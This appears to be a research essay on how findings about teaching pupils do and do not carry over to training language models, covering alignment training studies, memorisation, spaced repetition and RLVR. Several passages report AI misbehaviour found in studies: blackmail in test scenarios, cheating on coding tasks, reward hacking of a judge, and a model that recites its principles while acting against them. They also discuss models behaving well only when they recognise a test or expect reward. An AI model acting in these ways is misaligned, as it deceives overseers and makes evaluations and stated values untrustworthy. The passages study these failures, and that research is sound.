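Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI got broad improvements without first training the model on explanatory documents. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks the model to confirm a medical trial it cited earlier, and the model scores better if it withdraws a claim it can't verify.

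These conversations made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and a comparison model had the same amount of RL without them. The model trained on them did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a second run, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Improvement on tasks so unlike the health conversations counts against the idea that a model needs an explanation to generalise from good behaviour.

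The training involved reasons to some extent, because it rewarded the model for being open about how it reached its answer, among other traits. But the improvement came mainly from the choice of reward. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it showed no significant improvement on any of them.

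Anthropic's weak result from examples of good behaviour does not show that training on behaviour generally fails. Its examples all concerned one narrow kind of temptation, while OpenAI's criteria rewarded judgement on many kinds of question, even in the health conversations. Rewarding a model's own attempts may also work differently from having it copy responses, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning.

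### Can a model give the reasons without acting on them?

A model can learn to write a good argument for honesty and still behave dishonestly. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem in models they had trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about their values and blackmailed less. This is reassuring, but more training could have improved all three separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully applied what they learned about Claude to themselves.

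In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model choose crews for trading runs in an invented shipping business. It could follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example choices where following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

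Then they changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew won even though the charter favoured another. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

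In another of their experiments, a model trained with RL quoted the charter in its chain of thought but still chose the cheapest crew. It may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. The tasks were simple and invented, usually with one training run per condition, and the charter is a list of rules with little explanation. Even so, the results show that a model's account of its principles is weak evidence of what it will do.

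Kutasov's and Li's tests measured actions, which answers part of this objection but doesn't show that the written reasons caused the actions. A more direct check would be to remove or change the reasoning partway through and see whether the choice changes, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles. Written reasoning can also lead to worse behaviour, since training on long mathematics solutions made Qwen3-14B more willing to answer harmful requests.

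### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may also behave well because the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's experiments used models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenarios were published, so the models could not have remembered them. But a story in which an agent finds evidence of an affair just before a shutdown would seem suspicious even to a first-time reader. The advice conversations look much less like the tests, so a memorised response is unlikely, but they could still have made the model more alert to ethical traps.

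Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this with tests built from real user traffic. Their model did better than the comparison model on 14 of the 16 tests, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to artificial scenarios, though the gain is smaller than the 9.1-point average across all 53 tests. Their model also refused more often, so they checked whether that explained the improvement. When they counted only cases where neither model refused, theirs still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

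A model that behaves well because it expects a reward is harder to detect. In another experiment, OpenAI trained models on one of two sets of documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Late in RL, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor *Model Spec Midtraining* reports a control of this kind.

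### Explanations or more varied training?

Training data with explanations are often also more varied, and variety helps by itself. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the blackmail and similar tests improved faster during RL.

As a control, Anthropic also trained a model on the advice conversations without the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. These conversations still covered a wide range of dilemmas, but the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. So varied questions were not enough, and the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. However, the rewriting may have improved other aspects of the responses as well as the reasons. In Li's comparison of explanations with extra rules, which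 controls for length, explanations had a smaller advantage.

A negative result raises the possibility that simply reading about AI safety is what helps. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another on a similar amount in which they behave badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for its choice. After further training in reasoning, the two models did about equally well on most tests of conversation, and as well as or better than a model that had read neither set. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three showed no clear difference.

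This model had no later safety training, while Li's models were later trained on the behaviour that their documents explained. In Li's experiments, the documents and the conversations each worked much less well alone than together. Baines and colleagues likewise found that documents about rules were a weak substitute for training a model to follow them. Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules, and the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success on the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing a model applying them.

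## Where does the comparison with schooling break down?

A finding about pupils is a good guide to training models only if its cause also operates in models. Some of the best-supported findings about teaching depend on the limits of human memory, and others on what pupils want or how much practice fits into a school year.

### Memorising is cheap for a model

Kirschner and colleagues argued that beginners should be shown full solutions because searching for a solution fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. Training a model doesn't have this limit. A model can write thousands of tokens of false starts, and the update that follows draws on all of them. So cognitive load gives developers no reason to prefer training on copied solutions to reinforcement learning.

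Students and language models also differ in how easily they memorise, which affects what an exam shows about their ability. In the talk *Rules for Understanding Language Models*, Saphra imagines a student who has studied every calculus final from the past 50 years and gets an A+ on an exam made up of old questions. Saphra would still trust the grade, because learning calculus is much easier for a student than memorising 50 years of exams. For a language model, memorising the exams is easier, so the same grade is weak evidence that it can do calculus.

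Saphra's rule that a model memorises whenever it can is too strong, because networks often learn a shared pattern before they store individual cases. In one of Saphra's own examples, a family of models could continue a list of numbers after seeing it only once or twice in training, because they had learned to count from many other lists.

Varied practice does help models, as it helps students. In an experiment that Saphra describes, models answered questions about objects such as shiny metal spheres. Their success with a property like "shiny" depended much more on how many different contexts it had appeared in than on how often it had appeared.

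*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* leaves open whether multiplication tables help children understand multiplication or only save working memory. If they only save working memory, their success in schools is no reason to drill a model on products before teaching it arithmetic.

### Does predicting the next word count as recall practice?

Pupils who try to recall a passage remember more of it a week later than pupils who reread it. Pretraining has no equivalent of rereading, because the model predicts every token and gets an immediate correction.

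Most of these predictions, though, demand much less than recalling a passage. Roediger and Karpicke's students wrote down what they remembered with no text in front of them, while a model always has the preceding words as a cue. The model also practices predicting text in only one direction, which is the usual explanation for the reversal curse. The Boston class that named the capes in order is a closer match, because each name was a cue for the next.

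Recall can also strengthen a person's memory without any correction, as it did for Roediger and Karpicke's students. Answering questions after training doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model learns nothing lasting from a test unless a developer later trains it on the results. The benefit of frequent quizzes for pupils is therefore no reason to test models often. For the same reason, researchers can repeat a test on a model without the practice effect that raised scores in Sleight's memory experiment.

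In *TELLME*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the benefits of testing into training. They continued the pretraining of four small models on medical abstracts and financial news, and followed each text with three questions and answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions went beyond the text. For example, an article about a French banking bill could lead to a question about how high-frequency trading affects market volatility. Training covered the texts and the answers but not the questions.

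Average scores rose by 3.2 points over the starting models on finance tests, but by only 0.1 in medicine. Kim and colleagues also report 9.8% better long-term retention than with ordinary continued pretraining.

Some of the gain in finance may come from new information in the answers. But mixing the texts and answers also beat training on the same material in two separate stages, by 3.7 points in finance and 3.0 in medicine, and new information can't explain that difference. So practising with questions while learning a subject does seem to help, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies. But the model learned both the texts and the answers by predicting the next token, so this isn't the same effect as a pupil's gain from closing the book and trying to remember.

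### Can spaced repetition help a model?

People usually remember more if they spread out their reviews. One reason is that memories fade, so a review after a gap takes some effort. A model's parameters don't change while it is idle, so it forgets nothing even if it goes unused for a year. It forgets when training on new material changes parameters it relied on to remember the old material.

A few early papers tried to apply spaced repetition to language models. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) repeated a list of facts inside a prompt and found that the model recalled them better when other text separated the two copies. According to the paper, there was no obvious reason to expect this, since it had linked the human effect to biology. *Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy* (2024) cites spaced repetition as its inspiration, but its method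 mainly gives a model extra training on text that it predicts badly.

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the human practice by using SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that schedules reviews for people. Each training example gets a score from 0 to 5 based on how well the model predicts it. An example that scores below 3 comes up again at the next step. One that scores 4 every time returns after 1 step, then after gaps of 6, 15 and 38 steps.

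They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on recent changes to Wikipedia, and set aside a fifth of the training for older articles. The table shows its accuracy on 500 questions about the old material and 500 about the new:

| Training | Old material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Old and new text, chosen at random | 25.2% | 13.6% |
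| Old and new text, hardest examples first | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Old and new text, on the review schedule | 49.0% | about 20% |

The schedule protected old knowledge much better than random review did, and the fourth row suggests that a preference for hard examples can't explain this. With a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, the lead on old material was smaller, 51.6% to 46.2%.

These results warrant caution, however. The questions followed the style of a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. Several scores in the table are below that, so some of the models may have lost the ability to answer in the required form. Random review also cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 77.6% to 6.8%, far worse than no review, which is a strange effect for a small amount of old text. Atreya and colleagues trained only one model per condition in that comparison. The benefit for TinyLlama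 also nearly disappeared when they changed the share of old text from 20% to 5% or 35%.

The experiment didn't test the classic claim that spaced reviews work better than the same number of reviews close together, because random review also spreads examples out. It better supports the idea that developers should choose which examples to review by how well the model still predicts them. Advice to pupils about how many days to wait between reviews has no direct use in training.

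### Open books and closed books

A model can also learn from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user pastes in a page of new facts, the model can use them immediately without any change to its parameters, but it loses them once the prompt is gone. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

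In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset, from the work on the reversal curse, had 3,600 examples about invented celebrities. The model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning, because it kept choosing names it had been trained to produce.

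Another dataset described 110 kinds of animal and object in 2,200 short documents. The researchers replaced the real words with invented ones, such as "grud" for dog and "abme" for mammal, so that the model couldn't rely on pretraining. They put only about 275 of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts made the model mix up the documents. This resembles a limit on working memory, though it is far looser than a person's.

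In this dataset, the prompt still led to better results than fine-tuning on reversals and on deductions, such as concluding that gruds are warm-blooded because abmes are. The advantage was smaller and almost disappeared when the documents stated only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer.

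The gap between fine-tuning a model on facts and giving it those facts in the prompt was easy to close. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts in its prompt, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than prompting. A pupil does something similar by working out what a chapter implies with the book open and then learning the results for a closed-book exam.

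Learning from the prompt doesn't always generalise better than fine-tuning, though. Even in this study, a smaller Gemini model did worse on some tests, including deductions, when it learned from the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters to recognise strings from artificial grammars. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other grammars.

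In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), small models reversed relations stored in their weights more than 95% of the time but almost never reversed relations given in the prompt. With much more data, they reversed stored relations less than 5% of the time and got better at reversing those in the prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites another exception, in which a model could combine comparisons such as A > B and B > C when they were stored in its weights but struggled when they were in its prompt.

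*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the routes often differ. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. The paper argues that AI models in training store mainly what the current task requires, while people and animals can also remember the original episode and use it for something new.

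Models did better on many tasks of this kind when the researchers put the relevant past example back into the prompt. But the researchers always selected the right example, and finding it is often the hard part. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants remembered the story about the fortress but didn't think of it when they needed it.

Like models, people have fast and slow ways of learning. ScienceBlog, reporting on research by Jake Russin, contrasts learning the rules of tic-tac-toe in one sitting with practicing a piano piece for weeks. But a pupil can usually recall a good explanation after the lesson and think about it again. A model that reasons well from an explanation in its prompt may do much worse after fine-tuning on the same explanation, so results from prompting are weak evidence about fine-tuning, and vice versa.

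### The same lesson for people and models

Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* reports a small version of the comparison needed to test Sutskever's claim about efficiency. In 2025 they taught people and three models of about 70 billion parameters an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. The learners saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln was better than Einstein.

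People needed 10 repetitions on average to pass 90% accuracy. Fine-tuned models needed 35, while models with the earlier statements in their prompt needed no more than two. The test then added pairs in the opposite order and pairs further apart in the ranking. Fine-tuned models still got every practised statement right but did no better than chance when the names were swapped. Across the whole test, people averaged 86% to 90%, and fine-tuned models averaged 73% to 79%.

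Of the 54 people in the final analysis, 37 said that they had a ranked list in mind during the test, although nobody had asked them to make one. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B hadn't made such a list, but it answered perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in the prompt.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers excluded 18 of the original 72 participants for not learning the statements well enough. Fine-tuning speed also depends on the settings, and the models date from 2024. Still, this is decent evidence that people learn more from a few sentences than models do through fine-tuning. Sutskever made a similar point about pretraining when he told Patel that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

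The number of repetitions that works for a class is a poor guide for a training run. Ausubel's complaint that discovery learning takes too long also matters less for models, because a developer can run thousands of attempts at once. A method too slow for a classroom may therefore be a sensible way to train a model, if the improvement is worth the computing.

### Who chooses the question?

Students in an inquiry lesson choose at least some of what to ask, what evidence to collect and when they have enough of it. The children in Klahr and Nigam's study had to decide which ramps and balls to compare. In RLVR, a developer normally supplies the question and a checker stores the answer. Sutskever told Patel he had heard that all the companies had teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning.

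Training a model on fixed answers resembles homework with the answers at the back of the book, except that the model may make hundreds of attempts at a problem and learn only from the final mark. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that learning from only that mark was "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and would go back over a solution to see which parts had gone well.

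Klahr and Nigam's discovery group got no feedback, whereas RLVR marks every attempt, so the poor results of unguided discovery aren't evidence against RLVR. The success of RLVR isn't evidence for inquiry in schools either. Kapur's finding about failing before a lesson also doesn't carry over. His students' failed attempts seem to have prepared them for the explanation, but under RLVR a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

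It is also harder to guide a model than a student during the work. A teacher can look at a half-finished solution and give a useful hint. Developers can have another model judge the steps, but Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which the judge began to give perfect marks to solutions that started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Few teachers would make that mistake, but nothing like those solutions had appeared in the judge's training data, and the run reinforced whatever scored well.

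Agents that run their own experiments, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, come closer to inquiry. If a developer rewards success at tasks like these, training also reinforces good choices about what to try. Research on guided inquiry then becomes more relevant, especially the finding that help during an investigation improves learning.

Someone else usually sets an AI agent's goal, and Chandra and colleagues found agents poor at choosing interesting problems for themselves. A pupil also normally learns something from each investigation, whereas an agent starts the next one with the same weights unless a developer trains it on what it found.

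### Does it matter that models have no interest in the subject?

Kilpatrick and Bruner defended investigation partly because pupils work harder at something they want to find out. The training formulas include no term for interest, so a dull problem has the same effect as a fascinating one if the attempts and marks are the same. This argument for inquiry therefore does not support RLVR, nor is the worry that marks spoil pupils' curiosity an argument against it.

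Campbell's law still applies, because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to cheat.

Feelings may have another function that matters more for training. Sutskever told Patel about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever guessed that emotions help people judge how things are going before the outcome is known.

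Reinforcement learning has a counterpart called a value function, which estimates how an attempt will turn out before it ends. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever said that value functions didn't have a prominent role in current training, but he expected them to make it more efficient. One medical case is weak evidence for a theory of emotion, but the idea of using value functions in training doesn't depend on it.

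### Do weak students and weak models copy for the same reason?

Prior knowledge can mislead pupils and models in similar ways. When Karpathy wrote a program for training a small chatbot, he replaced a standard tool for coordinating several chips with his own code. He told Patel that the coding models of the time kept trying to put the standard tool back. The adults in the Luchins experiment made a similar mistake with the water jars.

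Karpathy concluded that stored knowledge can hinder a model and that developers should aim for a "cognitive core" with less of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubted this, because knowing more is hard to separate from being more intelligent. Research on expertise gives his reply some support, since chess masters' skill depends heavily on remembered positions.

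Han and McClelland tested the effect of prior expectations by ranking Elvis Presley above Einstein at chess for half of the learners. This lowered average accuracy by about 6 percentage points in fine-tuned models and about 5 in people. The drop was statistically significant only for models, but there were many more training runs than people, so this is weak evidence that models depend more than people on prior expectations.

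Too little knowledge also affects students and models in similar ways. Weak students often memorise what a solution looks like, as Ausubel's algebra students memorised types of problem. Ren and colleagues found that a small model copied the length and phrasing of good reasoning without getting much better at mathematics.

One cause could be the same for students and models. A learner who can't follow why a solution changes direction at a certain point can still learn that solutions contain phrases like "wait" and "alternatively". The small model did have particular trouble predicting when such words would appear.

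Pupils also copy for reasons that have no clear counterpart in models. A pupil may have too many new symbols to keep in mind, or may just want to get through the lesson. Models also copy for a reason specific to training, which rewards them for every token they predict, so common phrases can reduce their error long before they understand the argument. Even the larger Qwen3-14B went through a stage of long, aimless answers before it improved.

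Researchers could test whether pupils and models copy solutions for the same reason by teaching each the missing skill first and then giving them the same solutions as before. Pupils might practise simple equations before seeing a long algebraic proof, and a small model might train on short problems that require it to notice an error. If both stopped copying, missing knowledge would be the likely cause, but if only the pupils stopped, the resemblance would be mostly superficial.
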